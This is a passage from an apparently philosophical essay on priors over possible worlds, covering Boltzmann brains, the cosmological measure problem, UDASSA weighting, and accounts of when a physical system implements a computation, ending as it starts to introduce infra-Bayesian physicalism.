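The problem also affects attempts to derive a prior from physics. James Hartle and Stephen Hawking's no-boundary proposal is a formula for the quantum state of the universe, so it could help provide the weight P(w). *Susskind's Challenge to the Hartle-Hawking No-Boundary Proposal and Possible Resolutions* (Page, 2006) develops Leonard Susskind's objection that the formula favors a large, nearly empty de Sitter universe, where observers mostly arise by fluctuation and don't see the structure we see. One resolution Page considers seems to imply that inflation made the universe larger than $10^{10^{10^{122}}}$ megaparsecs.

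### The argument in steps

The argument that such theories are unacceptable has the following steps.

1. The theory predicts that among all observers with our present memories and surroundings, nearly all are fluctuations.
2. We should reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers with our memories and surroundings.
3. So if the theory is true, we are probably fluctuations.
4. A fluctuation's memories carry no information about the past, so we would then have no evidence for the theory.

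A more common version says that most observers in such a universe are brains in a void, that we aren't, and that the theory is therefore false. Carroll thinks this is too quick. We can see that we have arms and legs and are sitting in an office, but fluctuations can also produce bodies and offices. We might point a radio telescope at the sky, find the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and find it still there a second later. A fluctuation wouldn't be expected to pass this test. But nearly all the observers who remember passing it would still be fluctuations that had just appeared with that memory.

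### Whether the fluctuations happen

Boddy, Carroll and Pollack argue in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014) that Boltzmann brains don't form in empty de Sitter space. As Carroll explains their argument, the quantum state of this space is stationary, so it never changes. A detector placed there would register particles, but only because the detector itself isn't in equilibrium. Empty space contains no detector, so nothing happens that could produce a brain.

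Carroll admits that this depends on what it means for something to happen in a quantum state. If an event happens whenever it belongs to a set of histories that don't interfere with one another, as another view holds, then almost every cosmological theory contains Boltzmann brains, even one whose space is empty and at absolute zero. The argument also requires our universe to settle into the stationary state. If Dyson and colleagues are right that the region inside the horizon is a closed system with finite entropy, the universe never fully settles, and the fluctuations return.

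Our kind of space might also decay before any brains form. Bubbles of a lower-energy state would appear and expand at nearly the speed of light. But the space between them expands too, so they would fill it only if at least about one appeared per observable volume every ten billion years. Carroll estimates that even at that rate, the chance of a bubble hitting the Earth in a given century is one in 100 million.

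Norton doubts that the physics guarantees brains like ours. The theorem that systems return to earlier states applies to systems with a finite range of states, and our universe may be infinite. We could instead run the decay of a brain backward, but the weak nuclear force isn't exactly reversible. The reversed process would also have to stop at the moment of lowest entropy and turn around, and nobody has shown that a living brain can do this. These objections weaken any claim of proof, but Carroll's estimate doesn't require exact returns. It only requires small parts of the universe to pass through all their possible states, which he finds extremely reasonable, though he knows of no theorem that guarantees it.

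Norton also points out that most fluctuated brains would be "batty". Someone who remembers a year of sunrises has one of $2^{365}$ possible patterns of memories about whether the sun rose each day, and a fluctuation is no more likely to produce the regular pattern than any other. This still leaves a vast number of orderly brains in the long-lived universe, because dividing $e^{10^{122}}$ by $2^{365}$ subtracts only 253 from the exponent of $10^{122}$. But if we reason as if we were drawn at random from all observers, a theory in which most observers are fluctuations gives memories of a year of regular sunrises a probability of about $2^{-365}$, so our memories are strong evidence against it.

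### Whether we are typical

The step from proportions to probabilities assumes that we are typical of some group of observers. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, reject this as a general rule. Carroll retells their example, in which biochemists find that life had an even chance of arising in Jupiter's atmosphere, and that if it did, there are now $10^{12}$ intelligent Jovians. There are about $10^{10}$ humans, so if the Jovians exist, only about 1 percent of observers in the Solar System are human. Assuming that we are typical therefore lowers the probability of Jovians, without any observation of Jupiter, from one half to just under 1 percent.

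Critics answer that we can't do science without some assumption of this kind. In Srednicki and Hartle's example of red and blue cycles, we learned little by asking only whether someone somewhere sees red. According to *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007), anyone who reasons this way shouldn't build a second laboratory, because each extra laboratory makes it more likely that some laboratory gets any given result. *Typicality Defended* (2007) adds that a theory's probabilities for all possible observations should sum to one, but "someone sees red" and "someone sees blue" can both be almost certain.

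These replies show that we need a distribution over places, but not that it has to be uniform. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) notes that when we are free to compare theories, assuming typicality may not give our observations the highest probability. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) defends a weaker role for the assumption. Any researcher who repeats a measurement has to assume that the results are typical of the phenomenon, but this starting assumption could turn out to be false.

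Carroll prefers a rule proposed by Radford Neal, in which we use all our data and give equal weight to every observer who has exactly those data. The Jovians no longer matter, because they don't have our data, but Boltzmann brains with our memories still matter.

We could avoid the Boltzmann brain problem by giving weight only to evolved observers, as Hartle and Srednicki's approach allows. Carroll considers this cheating because the rule depends on a fact that the observers can't check. But every prior makes assumptions that the person holding it can't check. A better objection is that the only reason to adopt this rule is the answer it gives.

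### Theories that undermine their own evidence

Carroll concludes that a theory in which Boltzmann brains dominate is "cognitively unstable", a phrase he takes from the philosopher David Albert. If we believe the theory, we have to believe that our knowledge of physics is probably a random pattern in our heads, and then we have no reason to believe the theory. Norton credits Wayne Myrvold with the same response. Carroll admits that the theory could still be true and that no evidence could count much against it. He recommends giving it a prior weight at or near zero.

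This is a strange way to set a prior over worlds. Suppose two theories have equally simple laws, but in one, space decays slightly before it can produce many brains, and in the other, slightly after. The first would keep its full weight and the second would lose nearly all of it. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, objects that we don't need a special principle because ordinary Bayesian reasoning already rules out these theories. The batty brains illustrate how it could. But this works only if we compare ourselves with all observers. If we compare ourselves only with those who have our memories, as Carroll does, we have already assumed that the memories are orderly, so their order can't be evidence against the theory.

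In *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) argue that the instability shows only that someone who reaches the Boltzmann brain hypothesis in this way started from inconsistent assumptions, not that the hypothesis is false. They describe the entropy of the universe as a random process that behaves the same way in both directions of time. If we know only that the entropy was low at one moment, we should expect it to be higher both before and after that moment. The process doesn't specify which moment to use, and the choice determines what we can believe about the past.

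| Moment at which we fix a low entropy | What follows |
|---|---|
| The present | Entropy was higher in the past, so our memories are false |
| The year 1000 | Records of the last thousand years are reliable, but earlier history is an illusion |
| The Big Bang | Entropy has risen ever since, so memories are generally reliable |
| Both the Big Bang and the present | Our memories can be reliable, though entropy may have been falling very recently |

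Wolpert and colleagues hold that we should fix the entropy at every moment for which we have reliable data, not just at the present or just at the Big Bang. But our data about the Big Bang are records that exist now. To trust them, we rely on the second law of thermodynamics, the law that entropy increases, and our evidence for that law consists of more records. This reasoning is circular, so our trust in the records has to come from a prior rather than from the data.

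The hypothesis of a fluctuation in the year 1000 isn't unstable, since all of modern physics came later. However, entropy has risen since then, so this fluctuation would have to be much larger than one that produced only the present. Observers with a thousand years of real history would therefore be extremely rare among fluctuated observers.

A prior over world hypotheses breaks the circle naturally, because it gives weight to a law with an initial state instead of working backward from the present state. Low-entropy initial states can have very short descriptions. In the toy world, for example, one live cell takes 6 bits to specify. But even a world that began this way may later contain any number of fluctuated observers with our memories, so we still need to decide how much weight they get.

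### Counting in an infinite world

If a world contains infinitely many observers of both kinds, their proportions depend on the order in which we count them, as with odd and even numbers. Our universe could be such a world. *Time Since the Beginning* explains that inflation is driven by an unstable state of space, which decays like a radioactive substance but, in most models, expands faster than it decays. Its total volume therefore grows forever, and pieces of it keep breaking off to form "pocket universes". Anything that can happen in a pocket happens infinitely many times. Choosing how to compare these infinite numbers is called the measure problem.

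Suppose each pocket contains one evolved observer in its first year and one new Boltzmann brain in every later year. If E stands for an evolved observer and B for a brain, the history of each pocket is

$$E, B, B, B, B, \ldots$$

One pocket forms in year 0, two in year 1, four in year 2, and so on. Counting everyone who has appeared in any pocket by a given year gives the following numbers.

| Last year counted | Evolved observers | Boltzmann brains |
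|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 2,036 |

In the limit, half of the observers counted are Boltzmann brains. If we instead count 100 years of each pocket before moving on to the next, 99 percent are brains. If we count 99 evolved observers from new pockets for every brain, we still eventually include every observer, but only 1 percent are brains. All three results describe the same world, and nothing in its laws favors one order of counting over another.

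### Cutoffs and their failures

Cosmologists usually select a finite part of the universe, count the observers in it, and see how the proportions change as that part grows. A rule for selecting the finite part is called a cutoff.

The simplest rule counts everything that happens before a fixed proper time, which is the time measured by clocks that start together. This type of rule leads to the "youngness paradox", which Guth discusses in *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics*. If the number of pockets doubles every $10^{-36}$ seconds, it grows by a factor of $2^{10^{36}}$ every second. At any cutoff, pockets in which observers evolved one second sooner outnumber the others by that factor, so we should expect to live in the youngest universe that could contain us, though ours is about 14 billion years old.

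The same factor favors Boltzmann brains that form early. Waiting 14 billion years for evolution halves the relative number of observers about $4 \times 10^{53}$ times. By Carroll's formula, a brain that forms in radiation as warm as today's lowers the entropy by only about $10^{36}$, and less if the radiation is hotter. Most observers would therefore be brains that appear soon after their pocket does, the "babies" in the title of *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*.

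We could measure time by how much space has stretched instead of by clocks. The volume inside old pockets then grows about as fast as the number of new pockets, so the youngness paradox largely disappears. But the old pockets keep producing brains. Suppose each pocket in the toy example now doubles in volume every year. Let ε be the number of brains per unit of volume each year, and d the fraction of the volume that decays each year. For small d, the ratio of brains to evolved observers approaches about ε/d. If ε is about $e^{-10^{66}}$, evolved observers are in the majority only if the decay rate is higher than that, so brains outnumber them if space never decays.

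Another approach ignores everything outside one observer's horizon. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang develop such a description in *Eternal inflation* because, they argue, an observer can't assign a definite geometry to regions beyond the horizon. They find that any single path through spacetime eventually leaves the inflating region, so the description avoids the endless multiplication of pockets.

| Cutoff | What we count | Difficulty |
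|---|---|---|
| Proper time | Everything before a fixed clock time | Young universes and early brains dominate |
| Age of each pocket | Every pocket up to the same age | Brains dominate if pockets last long enough |
| Amount of expansion | Everything before space has stretched by a fixed factor | Brains dominate unless space decays faster than it makes them |
| One observer's horizon | Only what lies inside it | Brains dominate if the region lasts long enough, and the result can depend on the path chosen |

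Cutoffs can also make time seem to end. In the first toy example, whatever year we stop counting, about half of the evolved observers counted appeared in that final year, so the count includes none of their lives after it. If we treat the proportions as probabilities, every new observer has a 50 percent chance of not reaching the following year, even though nothing in the toy laws kills observers.

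Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues show in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010) that the geometric cutoffs used in cosmology also have this consequence. Under the most successful cutoffs, our galaxy is likely to run into the cutoff within the next 5 billion years. They describe this as a new type of catastrophe with a nonzero probability. It seems to me better taken as evidence against treating these proportions as probabilities, because a counting method has changed what we should expect to happen.

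### The cost of a false past

UDASSA doesn't need a sharp cutoff, because the weights of a world's addresses have a finite sum, and a finite number of addresses account for nearly all of it. We can use these weights to compare an evolved observer with fluctuated copies that have exactly the same memories. They are all in the same world, so the bits that specify its law and initial state cancel out.

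Suppose an address specifies a cubic centimeter of space and a second of time. With Carroll's volume of $10^{78}$ cubic centimeters and $10^{18}$ seconds since the Big Bang, there are $10^{96}$ such cells, and the evolved observer is in one of them. Identifying that cell takes 319 bits, plus about a dozen to mark where the time coordinate ends, or roughly 330 in total. A typical Boltzmann brain appears only after about $e^{10^{66}}$ seconds, and writing down such a time takes about $1.4 \times 10^{66}$ bits.

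Even if there are infinitely many of these brains, their number doesn't make up for the length of their addresses. They occupy about one cell in $e^{10^{66}}$, and the weights of all cells sum to at most 1, so the expected weight of all the brains together is at most about $e^{-10^{66}}$, or $2^{-1.4 \times 10^{66}}$, however long the universe lasts. Weighting observers by their coordinates gives the evolved observer almost all the weight, without any rule about evolution.

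Later moments also lose weight under this code, but much more slowly than under the cutoffs. Doubling the age of the universe adds about one bit to the code length, so a moment 5 billion years from now has about a quarter less weight than the present one.

The result is different if an address is a number on a list of matching observers. Suppose the list starts with the earliest observer, and the instructions for recognizing our memories take r bits. In the code for whole numbers that we used for the looped worlds, the number 1 takes one bit, so the evolved observer, who comes first, gets half the weight and all the later copies share the other half. Restricting the instructions to brains in empty space takes another s bits and removes the evolved observer from the list.

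| Address code | Evolved observer | All fluctuated copies together |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | $2^{-330}$ | About $2^{-1.4 \times 10^{66}}$ |
| List of matching observers, earliest first | $2^{-(r+1)}$ | $2^{-(r+1)}$ |
| List of matching brains in empty space | 0 | $2^{-(r+s)}$ |

UDASSA allows all these addresses and adds up their weights. A program can find copies by going to the evolved observer's coordinates, reading the memories there, and searching the rest of history for matches. It doesn't need to contain the memories or the time at which a match occurs. This makes it much shorter than a program that spells out a lifetime of memories, which would make r far larger than 330, and the two lists would hardly matter. If the search instruction takes c bits, the copies have a total weight of at least $2^{-(330+c)}$, which is $2^{-c}$ times the weight that coordinates give the evolved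 observer.

So when any program can serve as an address, the guaranteed advantage of the evolved observer falls from about $10^{66}$ bits to at most c. If c is 30, the copies have at least about a billionth of the evolved observer's weight. In a language with a very short command for "find the next match", they could have a substantial share of the total weight. We could avoid this by also penalizing running time, as the speed priors do, because the search has to run for about $e^{10^{66}}$ steps. But then we need a reason to believe that nature penalizes long computations, and such a reason is as hard to find for addresses as for worlds.

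Boltzmann's original universe, which is always in equilibrium, does worse under these weights. To find our memories there, a program has to describe them, for example by simulating a world with a Big Bang, reading the memories from it, and then searching the equilibrium world for a match. This takes more bits than just reading the memories from the world with the Big Bang.

A prior over observations gives a similar result. A co-author of *Realism about the external world* defends algorithmic idealism, in which a universal prior acts directly on an observer's present state. He argues that the theory makes "business as usual" far more likely than a sudden dissolution into radiation, regardless of how many Boltzmann brains exist. However, the programs in this prior include one that prints the evolved observer's record up to a certain second and then switches to a later copy. This program needs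 about c bits for the search and 60 to specify when to switch, so dissolution is only as improbable as those bits make it.

Under UDASSA, waiting won't tell us whether we are Boltzmann brains. If the world looks normal a second from now, the copies that have dissolved no longer match our memories, but the rest of history contains other copies that remember the extra second. The same search instruction finds them using the same c bits.

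## When a physical system runs a computation

A program that searches the rest of history for our memories has to recognize them, but a world hypothesis doesn't label any pattern of matter as a memory. One common answer is that an observer is anything that runs the right kind of program, whether in neurons or in silicon. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, calls this claim computational sufficiency. If it is true, we can find the observers in a world by working out which programs its parts run, although on the simplest definition of running a program, a rock runs every program.

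### The simple mapping account

A pocket calculator adds because we can match its voltages with numbers so that whenever the input voltages stand for 2 and 3, the circuit ends up in a state that stands for 5. The simple mapping account turns this into a definition. As Curtis-Trudel (2024) states it in *Computation in Context*, a system runs a program if there is a function f from the system's states to the program's states that preserves the transitions. This means that whenever the system is in a state p with f(p) = m, and the program's rule takes m to m′, the system must go into a state p′ with f(p′) = m′.

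In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object meets this condition for every finite-state automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a rule that gives the next state. The version of his proof below covers four minutes of the object's behavior instead of his seven.

1. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing light and gravity from its surroundings keep affecting it.
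2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:04 into four minutes. Let stage $s_1$ be the set of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ the set for the second minute, and so on. By step 1, no state belongs to two stages.
3. Choose any automaton and write down the first four states it passes through.
4. Map each stage of the rock to the automaton's state at that step.
5. The rock's stages now follow one another exactly as the automaton's states do, so the rock runs the automaton.

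| Minute beginning | Stage of the rock | Automaton that alternates between A and B | Automaton that goes to B and stays there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | $s_1$ | A | A |
| 12:01 | $s_2$ | B | B |
| 12:02 | $s_3$ | A | B |
| 12:03 | $s_4$ | B | B |

For the first automaton, "the rock is in state A" just means it is in $s_1$ or $s_3$. With enough stages, we could do the same for a chess program or a simulation of a brain. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time.

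The proof requires only a long enough series of different states. Under the "exactly one neighbor" law, the toy ring passes through 32 different patterns before it dies, so we can map it to 32 successive states of any system. There are $2^{32}$ ways to label those patterns A or B, one for each possible sequence of As and Bs. Choosing a labeling therefore takes 32 bits, the same as writing out the sequence. The mapping contains all the information about the automaton, as did a translation that could extract any record from a dead world by making a separate choice for each reading.

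This would make a prior over worlds useless. Every world that changes for long enough would contain every possible observer with every possible record. Our own record would then be no more likely in one world than in another, so we couldn't use any evidence to work out which world we are in. Counting observers wouldn't help, because every such world would contain the same ones. Infra-Bayesian physicalism also needs a criterion for whether a computation runs, and the bridge transform is meant to provide one.

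### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers argues that Putnam's rock matches only what the automaton does on one run, and that a real implementation must also get the transitions right in cases that don't arise. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses multiplication as an example. A multiplier must give the right answer for whatever numbers it receives, so mapping one event to 3 × 3 = 9 isn't enough.

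Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. If a cloud had passed at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state outside all four stages. And nothing in the rock corresponds to any states that the automaton doesn't visit on this run.

Under this condition, a world hypothesis needs more than a single history to determine which programs run, because a history leaves out what would have happened in other circumstances. On Chalmers's account, for example, the 16 laws that empty the toy ring at the first step may run different computations, because they would give different results for other patterns. A prior that merges worlds with the same history may therefore merge worlds with different observers.

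However, Chalmers also shows that a rock passes the test if it contains just a clock and a dial. The clock reliably moves through a series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Marks on the rock can serve as the dial. Consider an automaton in which A leads to B, B to A, C to D, and D to A. If it starts in A, it never reaches C or D, so we assign those states to the other setting of the dial.

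| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 (actual) | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

If the rock had been in state C, it would have gone to D. With more dial settings and a clock that never runs out, the same construction works for any automaton without inputs.

Automata with inputs are harder to match, because their next state depends on the input and a clock's does not. Chalmers gets around this too, by adding a memory that records every input. Each sequence of inputs then puts the system in a different state, which we can map to the state the automaton would be in after that sequence. The system still has to produce the right outputs, so an ordinary rock no longer qualifies. But a device that always prints zero, if it has a dial and an input memory, still counts as running a program that tests whether its input is prime and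 then prints zero either way.

*Triviality arguments against functionalism* (2009) examines and extends arguments of this kind. According to Godfrey-Smith's summary of the paper, these arguments are meant to show that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or merely describes behavior. If the first were true, every world would contain every observer. The second would be less damaging, but a huge table of stored answers would then count as the same observer as the person whose answers it contains.

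### Automata with separate parts

Chalmers's solution is to describe programs in more detail, as combinatorial-state automata. Each state of such an automaton is a list of component values, such as the values of the toy ring's cells, and the rule gives each component's next value from the current values and any inputs. To run the automaton, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and every combination of values must lead to the correct next state. A system that runs the toy ring's law must therefore produce the correct next pattern from each of the $2^{64}$ (about 18 billion billion) possible patterns.

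A rock with a clock and a dial fails because it doesn't have 64 regions that affect one another in this way. Giving each region its own input memory doesn't help, since each region's next value must also depend on the other regions. Every region could instead store a full copy of what all the regions contained at the previous step, but with three regions the stored information would triple at each step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as large after 100 steps. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could be a false implementation of this type, though he would still like a definition that excludes it. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

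This may be good enough for a theory of minds in our universe. But a prior also covers worlds with other laws and unlimited space, and the tripling system would fit in some of them.

Requiring distinct regions may also exclude too much, because computers with virtual memory move data around, so a component of a program has no fixed place. But Chalmers shows that if any property of the whole system could serve as a component, requiring separate parts would impose no constraint. The parts are even harder to identify in quantum systems. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007), which generalizes Chalmers's automata, warns that too much freedom would let us describe a finite quantum system by its energy levels and number the states of equal energy however we liked.

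### Whether unused possibilities matter

It is strange that an observer's existence should depend on events that never happen. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's question of whether a brain could lose its conscious experience because someone blocked a connection that wasn't going to carry a signal anyway. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, therefore defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system goes through the same series of states over a finite period as an automaton running a given program. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) makes the same case with a digital counter. If we know all the inputs a robot will receive, we can map the counter's successive numbers to the states of the robot's control program. If those states were enough to make the robot conscious, the counter would be conscious too.

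Something outside the system can also make the condition fail. Suppose a guard stands next to a computer and would smash it if any input differed from the one it actually receives. The guard never moves, but the computer would no longer respond correctly to other inputs. Philosophers call such cases "finkish". Koons and Pruss argue in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?* that these cases defeat every attempt to define mental functions by conditionals. They propose grounding functions in the powers of things instead. Chalmers allows that we may have to set aside extraordinary surroundings. We would then need a rule for what counts as extraordinary, and the number of observers in a world would depend on that rule.

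I think the counterfactual reply is still right about the rock, because a mapping made after the fact can fit anything. But the reply makes an observer's existence depend on facts about a world, and no observer's record can contain those facts.

### Causes, parts and purposes

We could also require the system's causes to match the program's. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, do this with interventions, which force some part of a system to take a chosen value. Let L be the physical system, H the program, and τ the mapping from L's states to H's. For each allowed intervention i on L there must be a matching intervention ω(i) on H, such that

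$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

In words, if we intervene on the system, let it run and then translate the result, we get the same answer as when we intervene on the program and run it.

Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One circuit computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether the two agree. A second circuit computes $D_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$, the final answer, directly from the four objects.

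No part of the second circuit records whether the second pair matches, so it seems to work differently. But $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree exactly when the second pair matches, so we can define $B_2$ as whether they agree. Interventions on $B_1$ and $B_2$ then correspond to more complicated changes in the second circuit, and the equation holds. If such redefinitions are allowed, the second circuit runs the first circuit's program.

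Unrestricted redefinitions bring back triviality. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that they make every neural network that solves a task count as running every algorithm for that task. The theorem assumes, roughly, that the network is large enough and loses no information about its inputs. The result is similar to Chalmers's result about input memories, but it holds even when we test the match with interventions.

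Sutter and colleagues also looked for such mappings in practice. They used language models that had to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. The algorithm they tested tracks the order in which the names appear. They trained a flexible mapping between model and algorithm, then measured how often an intervention changed the model's output as the algorithm predicted. It always did, even in untrained models with random connections.

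Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they don't think saying so explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we think the child uses the first circuit's method, we expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. A contrived mapping gives us no reason to expect that success. Prediction is a sensible standard for psychologists, but it makes the quality of a mapping depend partly on what the investigator wants to know, and a prior needs a rule that also applies to worlds nobody investigates.

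Other accounts distinguish computers from rocks by how they are organized. On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate its states according to a rule, regardless of what those states are made of. This excludes rocks and walls, which don't have that function. Shagrir examines each of Piccinini's requirements in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) also excludes rocks and walls, but without relying on purposes. It requires a physically organized way of writing and reading states, groups of physical states that survive small disturbances, and transitions that match the program. By this standard, a thrown rock does not compute its trajectory.

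Functions are hard to find in a world described only by its law and initial state. One tradition derives them from natural selection. On that view, a Boltzmann brain would have no functions and would run no program, even if it matched a human brain atom for atom. The view has the same drawback as giving weight only to evolved observers. If functions instead come from goals, we have to identify things with goals before we can identify observers.

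Neal Anderson and Piccinini avoid this in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024) by requiring the physical states to carry exactly as much information about the evolving computation as the program's own states do. Putnam's rock apparently fails because its stage carries information about how far the run has progressed, which the program's state A may not. This physical test is promising, but it still depends on how we divide the system into states.

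*Computational Implementation* (2016) treats physical realization as a basic concept, like cause or person, that we can clarify without reducing it to others, and doesn't try to define it. That may be true of the concept, but it leaves a formal prior without a rule for which worlds contain which observers.

### Whether the mapping does the computing

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether a waterfall plays chess. To use it as a chess computer, we would have to encode the board position in the water at the top and decode a move from the water at the bottom. The waterfall contributes nothing if the encoding and decoding programs could play just as well and as quickly without it.

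This rules out Putnam's rock, because someone has to run the automaton before they can write down the mapping. It also rules out the device with an input memory, since the mapping has to do the prime testing.

The test is clearest for hard problems that come in many sizes. It gives strange results for easy ones, because any mapping can add two small numbers by itself, so even a real adding machine might seem to contribute nothing. The test also doesn't apply neatly to an observer in a closed world, whose life is a single finite run and who isn't solving problems for anyone outside.

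*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses description complexity to judge whether a system's outputs are independent. If a system's earlier state determines its later one, the later output takes few extra bits to describe once we know the earlier output, so the two aren't independent, however we relabel them. The paper concludes that a wall has practically no intelligence, because distinct inputs produce no independent outputs from it. The definition requires a boundary between a system and its inputs. A whole world has no inputs, so we would first have to decide which part of it is the observer.

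### Accepting that everything computes everything

We could instead accept that every mapping counts. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a simulated man experiences time running forward while a computer calculates his states in reverse order. He concludes that the order and location of the states make no difference to his experience. Random events scattered across the universe would then be enough to form his mind and everything around him.

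The experiment in the novel doesn't establish this. The computer would normally have to calculate the earlier states before it could calculate a final state with the right memories, so the ordinary computation would already have happened in order. But someone who accepts the simple mapping account reaches the same conclusion without the experiment.

In *The Dust Theory*, Egan has doubts about the pure form of the theory because our universe is more coherent than the theory requires. In the toy ring, each sequence of 32 labels has exactly one mapping, so counting all mappings equally gives all histories equal weight. Observers assembled from dust should then expect their surroundings to dissolve into noise at any moment. To avoid this, we have to give some mappings more weight than others.

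Curtis-Trudel proposes a gentler way of accepting the conclusion. Perhaps every system runs every program under some mapping, but when we describe a system as a computer, the context has already settled our perspective on it. Whether the system runs a particular program from that perspective is a substantial question. This seems right for engineers, who know which voltages they chose to stand for 1. A prior over worlds has no such context, so someone has to choose the perspective, just as someone has to choose a reference machine.

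### Weighing mappings by their length

The most obvious fault of Putnam's mapping is that it is contrived. Instead of dividing mappings into good and bad ones, we could give each a weight that halves with every extra bit it takes to describe. A computation o then runs in a world w to the degree

$$W(o \mid w) = \sum_{f\,:\,f(w)=o} 2^{-\text{length}(f)}$$

where the sum covers all programs f that extract the run of o from the world's history. UDASSA does the same for observer-moments when it makes their addresses cost bits.

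If Putnam's mapping has to be a table, its weight soon becomes negligible, because a run of a billion steps needs a billion entries. But a mapping can instead use the rock as a clock. It counts the rock's stages, runs the observer's program for that many steps and outputs the resulting state. However long the run lasts, this mapping is only a fixed number of bits longer than the program. Requiring a short mapping therefore doesn't exclude the rock, but the mapping can't be much shorter than a program that generates the observer from nothing. Extra rocks don't change this, since the mapping gets all its information from the program inside it.

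For a record of 100 readings from the toy world, describing the world took 14 bits and reading the record from it took 17. In any other world, a mapping can simulate the toy world and read the record from the simulation. This takes the same 31 bits, plus r bits for the simulator and the instruction to run it.

| Where we find the record | Bits for the world | Bits for the mapping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
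| In its own world, by reading a cell | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| In one other toy world, by simulation | 14 | 31 + r | 45 + r |
| In all worlds together, by simulation | At least 0 | 31 + r | At least 31 + r |

The last row uses the fact that the weights of all worlds add up to at most 1. If we count only these mappings, all the simulated routes together have at most $2^{-r}$ times the weight of the direct one. The record is again useful evidence, since it favors its own world over any other toy world by a factor of $2^{14+r}$. But a longer record doesn't reduce the simulated routes' share, because the simulation also reproduces every later reading. If r is 30, the odds that we don't owe our existence to a contrived mapping of some unrelated world can never exceed about a billion to one.

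Aaronson's test suggests penalizing mappings for their running time as well. This would add at most 16 bits for simulating the toy world and about 7 bits for reading 100 cells. A time penalty is better justified here than it was for worlds, because the more work a mapping does, the less the physical system contributes. We would still have to decide how many steps are worth one bit. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade off a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

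Their experiments give some support to a graded answer. An elaborate mapping matched their largest language model to the algorithm at every stage of training, but simpler mappings worked only later. Mappings restricted to linear functions came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The complexity of the required mapping therefore distinguished a system that had learned the task from one that hadn't, which the existence of a mapping alone did not.

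A sum over mappings doesn't determine the number of observers. Chalmers notes that one brain implements many automata at different levels of detail, and that one computer running two suitable programs could have two minds. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, asks whether other theories of implementation can avoid assigning several minds to the same system. If two short mappings pick out almost the same automaton in one brain, the formula adds their weights unless we have a rule for when they describe the same observer.

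The lengths of mappings also depend on the language, as the lengths of laws do. To read $B_2$ from the circuit that never computes it, a mapping has to check whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. This takes five symbols, or 15 bits, in the language with AND, XOR and 1, but eight symbols, or 24 bits, in the language with AND, OR and NOT. The first language therefore gives this mapping 512 times as much weight as the second. Both languages describe the same circuit with the same wires and signals, so no measurement of the circuit could show which weight is right.

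## How infra-Bayesian physicalism derives which computations a world runs

Weighting mappings by their length still requires choosing a language for the mappings. Kosoy and Appel's formalism, infra-Bayesian physicalism, uses a counterfactual test instead of mapping physical states to a program's states. As Kosoy explained to Filan, a world runs a program if the physical world would look different for different outputs of that program. When someone types 7 × 9 into a calculator, the world runs the multiplication because the display depends on the answer. A rock's warmth doesn't depend on the answer, however we label the rock's states.

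The difficulty is that 7 × 9 can only be 63. Kosoy and Appel get around this by starting with a reasoner who hasn't done the calculation. This reasoner can consider what the display would show if the answer were 63 and if it were 64.

### Beliefs about outputs and physics

We begin with a finite list of programs. An assignment gives each program one output, and Γ (gamma) is the set of all assignments. If there are two programs and each outputs 0 or 1, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is the first program's output. Only one of these is correct, but a reasoner who hasn't run the programs doesn't know which.

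Some programs never halt and so have no output, but the assignments give them one anyway. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, because no evidence could contradict the invented output.

The other ingredient is Φ (phi), the set of possible physical states, where a "state" can be the whole history of a world. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, but Γ is the same for every hypothesis. For the toy world, Φ could be the set of all ways to fill in the 65,536 cell states, and for a Newtonian world, the set of all possible paths of the particles.

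A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief over pairs (y, x), where y is an assignment of outputs to programs and x is a physical state. It can therefore represent connections between the two, such as a screen that can show 1 only if a certain program outputs 1.

This belief is a set of contributions instead of one probability distribution. A contribution gives each pair a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to at most 1. If they add up to 1, the contribution is an ordinary probability distribution. If they add up to 0.8, we can think of it as a probability distribution with 0.2 of the probability removed.

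The set must meet three requirements:

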